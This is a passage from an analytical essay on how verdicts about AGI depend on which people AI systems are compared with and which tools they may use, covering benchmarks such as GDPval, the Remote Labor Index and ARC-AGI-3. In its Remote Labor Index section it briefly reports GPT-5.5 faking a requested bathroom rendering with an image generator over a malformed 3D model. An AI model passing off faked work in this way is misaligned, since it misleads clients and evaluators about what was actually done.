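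Two of the draft principles are relevant to comparing machines with people more generally. The first requires any data on human drivers to represent people who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, so the officials chose their reference group openly instead of leaving the choice to whoever runs the test. The second allows a vehicle to drive itself only within the limits of its design. A minibus that can drive only on one town's streets could therefore meet the human standard there, even though a competent human driver could also drive in the next town.

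### Essential functions and reasonable adjustments

Disability law has a test for whether the deaf bookkeeper from earlier is qualified for a job that involves telephone calls. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, a person is qualified if she can perform the job's essential functions, with or without reasonable accommodation. A function may be essential because the job exists to get it done, or because few other employees could take it over. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 similarly requires employers to make reasonable adjustments, which can include providing equipment.

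Answering the telephone probably isn't essential to the bookkeeper's job, so her employer could give the calls to a colleague or ask clients to email instead. But keeping the accounts is essential, and an American employer does not have to remove an essential function, so she could not demand that a colleague keep them for her. The employer also does not have to accept an adjustment that would cause undue hardship, such as a very high cost for a small firm.

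The test implies that using a tool doesn't make someone less competent. A blind lawyer who reads contracts with screen-reading software is doing a lawyer's work, because the software turns the text into speech and she supplies the legal judgement. Similarly, a machine that looks up tax rates or uses a calculator can still count as doing the bookkeeping. But if a human bookkeeper has to correct every entry, the machine is more like an employee whose colleague does the job for her. People who design AI tests have to make similar decisions about which tools to allow.

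The comparison is limited because legislators created these duties to stop employers from unfairly excluding people from work, and no machine has a claim to that protection. What counts as reasonable also depends on the employer's money and size, so a bookkeeper may be entitled to an interpreter at a bank but not at a corner shop.

### A licence for one job

Examiners, judges and regulators have shown that a minimum level can be fair to people who differ widely, as long as someone specifies the work and the reference group. Defenders of the minimum-competence reply can use this point, but none of these standards is meant to measure general intelligence. A nursing exam certifies that someone is fit to be a nurse, *Bolam* concerned one doctor's treatment, and *Nettleship* concerned one driver's steering.

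A defender of the job standard could, in principle, set a minimum level of competence for every occupation and count how many of these minimums a machine meets. With 15 judges for each of 1,500 occupations, this would require filling 22,500 panel seats. The defender would still have to decide how many of the 1,500 minimums a machine must meet to count as generally intelligent, which licensing bodies have never had to decide about a person.

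## Which people are AI systems compared with, and does the choice change the verdict?

OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people may one day trace the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model" (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. He had a commercial interest in saying so, since OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 Nvidia chips (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

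OpenAI did not make the claim formally in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. A week after the launch, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold. Without one of these, nobody can check whether they are right. Researchers have proposed several, which differ most in which people they compare AI systems with.

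### Adults who already have the skill

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates a system on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. The lowest level for AI, "Emerging", means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everybody. To be rated at a given level, a general system has to reach it on most cognitive tasks.

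From "Competent" upwards, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. If the task is writing English, the comparison is with people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the test meaningful for tax law, which most adults cannot practise at all, but it also makes the same percentile much harder to reach in a rare skill than in a common one. If everyone who has the skill outperforms everyone who lacks it, then:

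rank among all adults = 100 − (share of adults with the skill) × (100 − rank among skilled adults)

| Level | Rank among skilled adults | If every adult has the skill | If one in ten has it | If one in a hundred has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 50th | 50th | 95th | 99.5th |
| Expert | 90th | 90th | 99th | 99.9th |
| Exceptional | 99th | 99th | 99.9th | 99.99th |

An ordinary nurse would probably not be "Competent" on Morris and colleagues' scale. She may write a letter as well as the median literate adult, but in drafting a contract she would have to match the median lawyer. With thousands of such tasks on the list, she would fall short on most of them and be rated "Emerging", the level they gave ChatGPT in 2023. They call that level "Emerging AGI", so the scale still treats her as generally intelligent, but at the lowest level.

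Morris and colleagues also sort other people's definitions into their levels. They match Legg's typical person to "Competent", but think OpenAI's charter fits "Exceptional" better, which would mean that the "humans" a machine must outperform are close to the best in each skill. They like the charter's definition because it ignores how a machine works and offers a yardstick. But they doubt that economic value captures all of intelligence, since artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear price.

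Nobody can yet apply the levels precisely, because there is no agreed list of tasks. Morris and colleagues acknowledge this and treat their own classifications as approximate.

### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems with one kind of person, a well-educated adult. To count as AGI, a system must have mental abilities at least as broad and as strong as that adult's. The paper takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. It divides them into ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

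| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero for storing memories, meaning neither could keep what it learned from recent experience.

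Hendrycks and colleagues say that they are measuring "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and that their standard is not the combined knowledge and skill of all educated people. This in effect accepts the exclusion argument. However, a pass mark of 100 still compares AI with a composite human, because few educated people could answer all of the sample questions, though many could answer any one of them. The questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the Guardian Council in Iran and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture, and the mathematics includes calculus.

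Suppose the nurse scores 88 because she has forgotten her calculus and never studied art history. The deaf bookkeeper loses most of the ten points for auditory processing, plus some for working memory, which Hendrycks and colleagues test partly with sounds. Read literally, their definition sets a standard for machine general intelligence that neither woman meets. They could avoid this by setting the pass mark at what well-educated adults typically score. If that were 85, GPT-5 would have been about two-thirds of the way to passing.

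A total score can also hide which abilities are missing. The nurse lost her 12 points in small amounts and could recover most of them with a few months of study. A machine could score 90, with perfect marks on everything except memory storage, and still be unable to hold a job that required remembering last week's instructions.

### Adults who finished secondary school

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) object that earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Their framework, from Google DeepMind, would test people and AI systems on the same tasks under the same conditions. The people would be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

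The framework also has ten abilities, but they are a different set. Eight are basic: perception, generating outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, knowledge of one's own thinking, and executive functions (planning and self-control). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Burnell and colleagues would report the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms in each ability, instead of adding up points.

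They think that a system below the median in even one ability shows "significant cognitive weaknesses". Few people would escape that description. If the ten abilities were unrelated, the share of people above the median in all of them would be (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. In reality, people who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others. If scores follow normal curves and every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5 (where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched), the share is:

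1 ÷ (number of abilities + 1) = 1 ÷ 11, or about 9 per cent

Ten of every eleven people who finished secondary school would then have a significant cognitive weakness. Burnell and colleagues also write that a system behind humans in one or more abilities clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence. If "behind humans" means below the median, the same reasoning implies that most humans cannot match it either.

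The opposite mistake is also possible. Burnell and colleagues say a system above the median in all ten abilities can match at least half of the sample. It outperforms half of the sample in each ability, but not the same people each time. With the same correlations, a system exactly at the median in each ability would equal or beat only about one person in eleven in all ten.

A lower standard would describe people better. If the standard were only the 10th percentile in each ability, about 60 per cent of the people in the sample would meet it. It would still require breadth, since a chess program would fail in nearly every ability, but it would allow for the ordinary weaknesses that people have.

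The framework had produced no results when DeepMind published it in March 2026, and the profiles in the paper are hypothetical. Days later, Huang claimed that AGI had arrived, and Fortune (2026) discussed his claim alongside DeepMind's attempt to make such claims testable.

### The top tenth of every profession

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, uses the most demanding standard of the four. It counts a machine as AGI only if it is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

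By definition, nine in ten bookkeepers are not above the 90th percentile in bookkeeping. The tenth passes in bookkeeping but fails in law, software and all the other occupations, so no person comes close to passing in every occupation. Even a team with one typical professional from each occupation would fail in every occupation on the list.

This definition may suit economic forecasts, because once a machine met it, employers would have little reason to prefer a person for desk work. But, as with the job standard, anyone who waited for that would recognise human-level intelligence late.

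### Professionals who made the test

Building a test from paid work also means choosing a reference group, the people whose work is used for comparison. For OpenAI's *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited experienced professionals from 44 occupations, including lawyers, registered nurses and concierges. Each needed at least four years in the occupation and a record of recognition and promotion. They averaged 14 years of experience, and fewer than one in ten applicants were selected. They wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, and each task takes an expert about seven hours on average.

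For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the professional's work with the model's. They weren't told which was which, though a model's style sometimes revealed which work was its own. Each comparison took over an hour, and experts made nearly 2,000 for each model. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which the expert preferred its work or called a tie.

The judges often disagreed. If a judge's verdict counts as 1 for the machine, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for the human, then:

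agreement between two judges = 1 − the difference between their verdicts

On average, pairs of judges agreed 71 per cent of the time. They would have agreed about half the time by tossing coins, so experts seem to share a fairly loose standard of good work in their occupation. A small lead for the human or the machine therefore means little on any single task.

When OpenAI published GDPval, a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, had the top score of 47.6 per cent. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* gives 13.7 per cent for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released about 15 months earlier. By the time of Patwardhan and colleagues' 2026 conference poster on *GDPval*, the top model had reached roughly 74 per cent. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI claimed GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6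 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer assignments. Outsiders have more trouble checking an internal test, and a gain on the new version cannot be added to the earlier 74 per cent.

A competent accountant would score far below 74 per cent. Only 5 of the 220 tasks are in accounting. Suppose she matches or beats the chosen expert in half of those and in a tenth of the others, since some of them, such as turning supplied notes and screenshots into a manual for a golf club's concierges, are within reach of any careful office worker. She would then score about 11 per cent.

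She still has abilities that GDPval doesn't measure. Its tasks come with full instructions and require one finished document, so they don't test whether someone can phone a client or work out what a boss wants. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when they received less context. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that high scores on such self-contained tasks would not mean that a machine could take over a whole profession.

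### Freelancers and their clients

The Remote Labor Index uses projects that clients paid for. It contains 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, such as architecture, animation and audio, and they represent over 6,000 hours of work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* adds that 358 verified freelancers supplied the projects, worth $144,000 in total. The average project took about 25 hours and was worth about $600.

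Human evaluators judge whether a client would accept the machine's work as at least as good as what the paid professional delivered. When the index appeared in 2025, the best agent met this standard in 2.5 per cent of projects. By July 2026 the best agent, Claude Fable 5, had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (The Decoder gives 16.1). Opus 4.8 reached 8.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 6.3 per cent.

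The center also tried an automated judge, which ranked the models in the right order but scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9 per cent, nearly three times the figure from human judges. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how an automated judge can score work too high. A client wanted a picture of a redesigned bathroom, rendered from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a malformed model and used an image generator to fake the picture. A judge would notice this only by opening the 3D file.

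Fable 5's score of 15.8 per cent looks like a clear failure, but less so when compared with a single freelancer's. If all 23 fields had the same number of projects, and a freelancer succeeded in every project in her own fields and in none outside them, she would need to work in at least four fields to score higher.

| Human comparison | Share of projects completed | Fable 5, at 15.8% |
|---|---|---|
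| An adult with none of these trades | about 0% | ahead |
| A freelancer with one trade | 4% | ahead |
| A freelancer with three trades | 13% | ahead |
| A freelancer with four trades | 17% | slightly behind |
| A different professional for each project | 100% | far behind |

The index's comparison is with the composite human in the last row. That is sensible for a client, who can hire an animator for one project and an architect for the next. The other rows are better for judging whether Fable 5 has a human range of skills. The single-trade freelancer does have one large advantage over Fable 5, because her client knows in advance which projects she can finish.

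The verdict depends on the test as well as the people AI is compared with. GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, which uses a well-educated adult as the standard, but completed only 1.7 per cent of the freelance projects, according to United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*.

A newer test, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), focuses on the work where its makers expect AI to earn the most. It covers 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance and law. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12 per cent in November, and GPT-6 Astra came third with 9.6 per cent. No model completed any of the legal tasks, and only Google's Gemini 4 Carbon completed any in finance. Safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra, and Astra ranks first if the three fields affected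 by the filters are excluded.

If the 11 fields count equally, a specialist who completed every task in her own field and none in the others would score about 9 per cent, nearly the same as Astra. Few biologists or lawyers would complete every task in a test this hard.

### Is Astra AGI?

The AGI Society, which organises the main conference on AGI research, assessed Astra against a long list of proposed tests, including Turing's and Nilsson's. For some, such as Turing's, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The society concluded that no test for AGI is generally accepted and that several proposed parts of general intelligence have not been tested directly in Astra.

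The society also warns against crediting Astra with other systems' achievements. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the mathematics of fluids. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. Counting the proof in Astra's favour means comparing people with several AI systems combined, which is as misleading as comparing one system with the combined abilities of many people.

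The table applies each reference group to Astra itself where there is evidence, and to related models where there isn't.

| Reference group | What Astra would have to do | Evidence | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled adults | match them on a wide range of non-physical tasks | Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT at this level in 2023 | yes |
| One competent adult | do as wide a range of desk work as she can | about the same GDPx score as a specialist who completes everything in one field | probably, if the tasks are clearly specified |
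| Median skilled adults | match them on most cognitive tasks | the top model on GDPval matched or beat experts in 74% of comparisons, but Astra scored only 41.4% at automating office workflows | arguable |
| Well-educated adults | score 100 in ten domains | GPT-5, a year older, scored 57 | unknown |
| Adults with secondary schooling | reach the median in ten abilities | Burnell and colleagues have published a method but no scores | unknown |
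| 99th percentile of skilled adults | match them on most cognitive tasks | 9.6% on GDPx | almost certainly not |
| 90th-percentile professionals | beat them in every non-physical occupation | no GDPx task completed in law or finance | almost certainly not |

Brockman's remark is therefore defensible if Astra only has to match one competent person at desk work, but false if it has to match leading professionals in every field. His company's charter sets a standard close to the second, at least as Morris and colleagues read it.

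Critics of claims about AGI also choose which people to compare AI with. According to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the research firm Forrester, Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus is one of Hendrycks's co-authors, but in this dispute he used ten tasks that he had proposed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. The two agreed that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, and that critics keep moving AGI further away. The objection is fair if Marcus treats failure on those tasks as proof that a machine lacks general intelligence, since most people would fail them too. But it doesn't answer his complaint about Huang, who gave no standard.

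The computer scientist Toby Walsh, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* (2026), thinks the "general" in AGI probably means that there will never be a single test for it. There may also be no single moment when AGI arrives. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged how well AI did more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. They found that AI mostly improves gradually across many tasks at once, and seldom leaps ahead in a few. A machine that improves this way will overtake unskilled adults, typical adults and leading professionals in different years, so when people announce AGI will depend on which group they compare it with.

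### Calculators, notes and search engines

The comparison also depends on which tools each side may use. People taking intelligence tests usually have to leave their phones outside, but AI systems increasingly come with search engines, calculators and other programs built in. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, because companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together and nobody will use the model without them anyway. They acknowledge that a model would then seem to become more intelligent whenever its makers added a tool, so they recommend giving the people in the comparison the same tools.

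Giving people and AI systems the same tools doesn't solve every problem with comparing them. Burnell and colleagues note that if both may search the internet in a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures memory. The tools also have to be limited, because people who could use every tool could use the AI system being tested, copy its answers and never do worse.

The paid-work tests are meant to give machines what a professional would have. For the Remote Labor Index, agents get a computer with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and, in Fable 5's case, a budget of $150. A second agent criticises the work until it approves it or the money runs out. This seems fair, since many freelancers also ask somebody to look over a draft. Denying a machine drawing software would be like asking an architect to work without it.

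Hendrycks and colleagues take a stricter view. They want to know whether a system has the underlying human abilities, so they distrust tasks that it could solve by using a strength to make up for a weakness. By their standard, an assistant that saves notes about its users and looks them up later has not shown that it can store memories. That is reasonable for a test of memory, since we wouldn't say that a man with amnesia had recovered just because he kept a good diary.

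Hendrycks and colleagues are less strict about some other differences between machines and people. A language model receives typed text directly, without having to see any letters, which Burnell and colleagues describe as an easier version of reading. Hendrycks and colleagues still give GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing. They say they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors or limbs, but they give points for a natural-sounding voice, quick reactions and accurate mouse movements. A machine's total therefore depends partly on which shortcuts they happened to allow.

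The man with the diary might still be a competent bookkeeper, provided he wrote everything down and checked it each morning. An employer would judge him by his accounts, as would a researcher who wanted to know what problems he could solve. Both would have good reason to let a machine keep its notes. But a psychologist studying his memory would take the diary away. The choice of whether to allow notes also affected Astra's best-known result in September, on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the standard conditions and 99.9 per cent when it could keep its own reasoning from one move to the next, as human players do.

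## Does doing jobs well show general intelligence or only acquired skill?

A bookkeeper with 20 years' experience closes the accounts faster than a trainee, but this doesn't show that she is more intelligent, because she has had more practice. The same doubt applies to a machine, whichever people we compare it with. It may do a job well because it can deal with new problems, or because somebody has already prepared it for that job.

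### What someone can do and what they can learn

Suppose a firm creates a job unlike any existing one and gives three candidates two weeks of training for it. A score of 50 out of 100 is adequate.

| Candidate | Bookkeeping today | New post, before training | New post, after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping program | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Experienced bookkeeper | 85 | 10 | 35 |
| Nurse | 15 | 10 | 60 |

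The program ranks first in bookkeeping, an acquired skill, and the nurse ranks last. The order is reversed for learning the new post, where the nurse gained 50 points, the bookkeeper 25 and the program none.

Several writers think that only learning of this sort shows intelligence. In 2024 the psychologists Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai distinguished the ability to reach new goals from skill that comes from training. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, holds that AGI is about working out what one does not yet know. The AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 that general intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from an organisation he co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In its simplest form, the idea is a ratio:

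learning efficiency = skill gained ÷ resources used to gain it

The nurse gained 25 points a week. If she had done similar work before, her score would be weaker evidence of her ability to learn, so Chollet also accounts for what the learner knew at the start.

The foundation's definition is ambiguous. If acquiring "any skill a human can" means acquiring every skill that some human can, nobody meets the definition, because few people could become both a concert violinist and a brain surgeon, however long they trained. So testing learning instead of skill doesn't by itself answer the exclusion argument.

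Acquired skill is still evidence of an ability to learn, though not always in whoever has the skill. A good electrician learned the trade herself, but when an old-fashioned chess program plays well, its programmers did most of the learning. Language models are harder to classify because they acquire their skills in training, but from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

### What intelligence tests predict about people at work

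Even in people, good work is fairly weak evidence of high intelligence. In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. In 2022 Sackett, Zhang and colleagues lowered the estimate to about 0.31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*.

Given a correlation, the best straight-line prediction is:

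expected performance = correlation × test score

Both are in standard deviations from the average. The table applies the two estimates to bookkeepers who close an average of 50 accounts a week, with a standard deviation of 10. It assumes that scores and output follow normal curves.

| | Correlation of 0.51 | Correlation of 0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in performance that test scores predict | 26% | 10% |
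| Expected accounts a week for someone one standard deviation above average on the test | 55.1 | 53.1 |
| Chance that the higher scorer of two workers is also the better performer | 67% | 60% |
| Expected IQ of a worker one standard deviation above average in performance | 108 | 105 |

The last row matters most here because it estimates intelligence from work performance. A bookkeeper who outperforms five-sixths of her colleagues probably has an IQ only a little above the average of 100.

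The two estimates differ because of a correction for selective hiring. When a firm chooses staff by test score, they all have fairly high scores, so the correlation between score and job performance is weaker among them than it would be among all applicants. Researchers therefore raise the figure. Hiring the top half of applicants by test score reduces the standard deviation of scores among staff to 60 per cent of that among applicants, which justifies raising the correlation by about two-thirds.

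But many studies tested existing staff, whom firms had usually chosen in some other way, such as by interview. Sackett and colleagues calculate that the correction in such cases should generally be less than 10 per cent. Earlier researchers had often applied the large correction from studies of applicants to every study. The large correction would raise a raw correlation of 0.25 to about 0.4, while the small one would raise it to less than 0.28.

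The new estimate is still disputed. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenge the reasons for leaving studies of existing staff uncorrected. Other critics object that the estimate ignores how complex the jobs are. *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, from SIOP, the American professional body for work psychologists, reports that structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions, may now be the best predictor. The dispute matters little for judging intelligence by work, because even the higher estimate leaves about three-quarters of the variation in performance unexplained.

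None of this shows that jobs need little intelligence. Every licensed lorry driver has passed an eyesight test, so differences in eyesight may hardly predict who has accidents, even though driving requires sight. Similarly, everyone in these studies may have had enough general intelligence to do the job, in which case differences in performance would come from training, effort and health. The correlations describe differences between people, so we can't use them to work out how much intelligence a job needs or whether a machine could do it with none.

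### Human tests given to machines

Vocational exams have the same limitation, because they take ordinary human abilities for granted. In *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, Davis gives the example of a program that might answer a school exam question about what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, but be unable to say whether a watermelon can be folded. No examiner would think to ask a person the second question.

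Machines can also do well by finding patterns that the examiner didn't know were there. Davis describes a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers paid people to write the second sentence of each pair, and these writers developed habits, such as contradicting the first sentence just by adding "not". Programs could classify the pairs fairly accurately from the second sentence alone. They also did well on the held-back questions, because the same writers had produced those.

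Davis's examples come from about 2020. Today's models would handle most of them, but they may still have gaps that an exam made for people doesn't test.

Months of real work would reveal many of these gaps. But even a good record on a hospital ward doesn't show whether the machine could learn a different job.

### A program for every job

A system could consist of 1,500 narrow programs, one for each occupation on a list like Nilsson's, and a switch that sends each task to the right program. It would pass the job standard because it could do every job on the list, but it couldn't do any of the work in a new occupation until engineers wrote another program.

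The job standard counts the jobs someone can already do. It can therefore exclude someone who has general intelligence, as the exclusion argument showed, and include something that lacks it, as the bundle shows.

Nilsson himself asked in a 2008 lecture whether some combination of the skills researchers had programmed, such as playing games, proving theorems and recognising speech, would add up to human-level AI. He left the question open. Psychologists take the correlations between people's mental abilities as evidence of a general ability. MIRI argues that a bundle of narrow programs would probably show the same pattern, because a faster computer would improve many of them at once. A machine whose scores rise and fall together may therefore still be unable to learn anything new.

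A defender of the job standard could reply that nobody could build such a bundle of separate skills. Jobs overlap and require skills in combination, such as calming a patient in Spanish while working out a dose. Davis notes that a person with two skills can normally do a task that needs both, but that this isn't true of programs. With 1,500 skills there are 1,124,250 possible pairs (1,500 × 1,499 ÷ 2), far too many for engineers to program one at a time.

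Jobs also change. Suppose that each year 5 per cent of the jobs the bundle can still do change too much for its programs, and nobody updates them. The bundle can do 51 per cent of jobs after 13 years and 49 per cent after 14. It would pass the job standard for 13 years without learning anything, and then fail. The defender's reply works only if holding a job includes adapting to such changes, in which case the standard is already partly a test of learning.

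Developers can build up a single language model's skills in much the same way as a bundle's, although the two look very different. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models can automate work where they know enough about the field and can check answers exactly. Companies then pay for data and checking programs in one field after another, wherever they expect a profit. A model that learned 1,500 occupations this way might be no better than the bundle at learning the next one. The foundation published this account in spring 2026, when it thought machines were still far from learning efficiently, but results from its own tests soon gave it reason to reconsider that view.

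### Nilsson's teachable machine

Nilsson wanted a single machine that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. In the passage that Adams and colleagues quote, he proposes starting it with a minimal but still extensive set of abilities, including the ability to improve through learning. The first requirement on Adams and colleagues' own list is similar. It says that new tasks must not require anyone to reprogram the machine.

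Nilsson's *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010) describes a challenge he set in 1996, which was to build a robot that runs errands in an ordinary office building. The robot must do, or learn from instruction to do, any task that people could reasonably expect of it, given its sensors and limbs. It must also work for a year without going back to the factory for reprogramming. Nilsson thought its makers could not foresee every task, so the robot would have to learn some of them on the job and could not rely only on preprogrammed skills.

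He traces the idea to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that programmers imitate a child's mind and then educate it. He also cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wanted machines first to recognise objects like a two-year-old, use language like a four-year-old, handle things like a six-year-old and understand people like an eight-year-old.

Whether the teachable machine is a good reply to the exclusion argument depends on whether "any of thousands of jobs" means any one job or all of them. With several years to train, the nurse could probably learn any one of the jobs, but not all of them. MIRI seems to mean any one job when it guesses that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly every vocational exam if they had a lifetime to train for each, which would take about 1,500 lifetimes for all the exams.

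So Nilsson's remedy answers the exclusion argument, provided that it requires the ability to learn any one of most jobs and allows enough time. It can't require this of all jobs, because everyone has some they could never learn. The time allowed is just as important, because an adult with only a month to train would fail. In the earlier estimate, that adult could learn any one of only 15 per cent of the jobs.

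Speed also explains why machines may pass the job standard more easily than people. A machine that could learn a job in a day would learn 751 of the 1,500 jobs in about two years, which is enough to pass. A slower machine that could learn the same jobs would fail. Passing therefore depends on fast learning as well as general intelligence.

Time isn't the only cost of learning. These invented figures compare two ways of learning bookkeeping.

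| | Human trainee | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 months | 1 day |
| Invoices studied | 5,000 | 2 million |
| Cost of training | $20,000 | $300,000 |

The machine learns about 180 times faster, but it needs 400 times as many examples and 15 times as much money. An employer might not mind, since copying a trained program costs almost nothing, and 10,000 firms could split the cost at $30 each. But the number of examples is the better measure of how well the machine copes with something new, because a new situation may provide only a few.

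Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes a test related to Nilsson's idea. A judge designs several days of work for the candidate to do through an ordinary computer, but doesn't tell the candidate in advance what the work will be. For example, the candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls while still getting feedback. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

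Because the judge keeps the job secret, the machine's makers can't prepare it for that job. But the machine may already have learned call-centre work from its training data, and would then pass without learning anything. The skilled human it is compared with can also rely on old skills. A fairer test would give the same lessons to the machine and to a person new to the work, and compare how much each improves. The judge should also choose several jobs at random. A machine that could learn only a fifth of all jobs would pass a single trial 20 per cent of the time, but three in a row less than 1 per cent of the time.

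### Games without instructions

The best-known test of learning is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from Chollet's foundation. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a square. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the aim, so the player has to work them out by exploring and then win a series of levels, each building on the earlier ones.

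To keep acquired skill out of the test, the designers used only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as that objects persist, that things fall and that some things pursue goals. They left out words, numbers and cultural symbols, such as green for "go". The foundation publishes 25 of the 135 games as examples and withholds the other 110, which are harder and deliberately different.

The score depends on the number of actions the player takes, compared with a human baseline:

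score for a level = (human actions ÷ player's actions)²

A machine that needs 20 actions where people need 10 scores 25 per cent, and one that needs 100 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two finished it. The baseline for each level is roughly the median performance among those who completed it. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that humans can solve all the games, while the best model in March 2026 scored 0.5 per cent.

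But the humans' perfect record is a composite, since different people may have finished different games. Suppose a typical member of the public finishes half of the games in the baseline number of actions, and completes two of the five levels in each of the others. She scores 100 per cent on the first half and 20 per cent on the second, or 60 per cent overall. These figures are invented, but they may be roughly right, since the foundation says that six or more people solved many of the games.

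Other studies select people in a similar way. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, an October 2026 study in which people described their thoughts as they played, gave them ten minutes to win a practice game and dismissed those who didn't. It then based its analysis on 144 completed games. This is a sensible way to study how people succeed, but it can't show how often they fail.

### Astra's two scores

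By September 2026 machines had caught up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra two scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, on the 55 withheld games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. For the lower score, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. For the higher one, it could also compress long records of play and keep its reasoning between moves. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8 per cent under the standard conditions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

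The lower score is right for comparing Astra with other models, because they all played under the same conditions, but the higher score is better for comparing it with people. When Astra kept its reasoning and ran at the highest effort setting, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It also invented a shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves.

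Memory had affected earlier scores too. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described how keeping the reasoning and compressing the record had helped Sol score higher. In October, *When the harness decides success* (2026) reported more mixed results. An AI agent completed three of eight levels in one game under one set-up and all eight under three others, but in another game it did not get past the second of six levels under any of three set-ups. These results are suggestive at best, because each set-up had only one or two counted runs.

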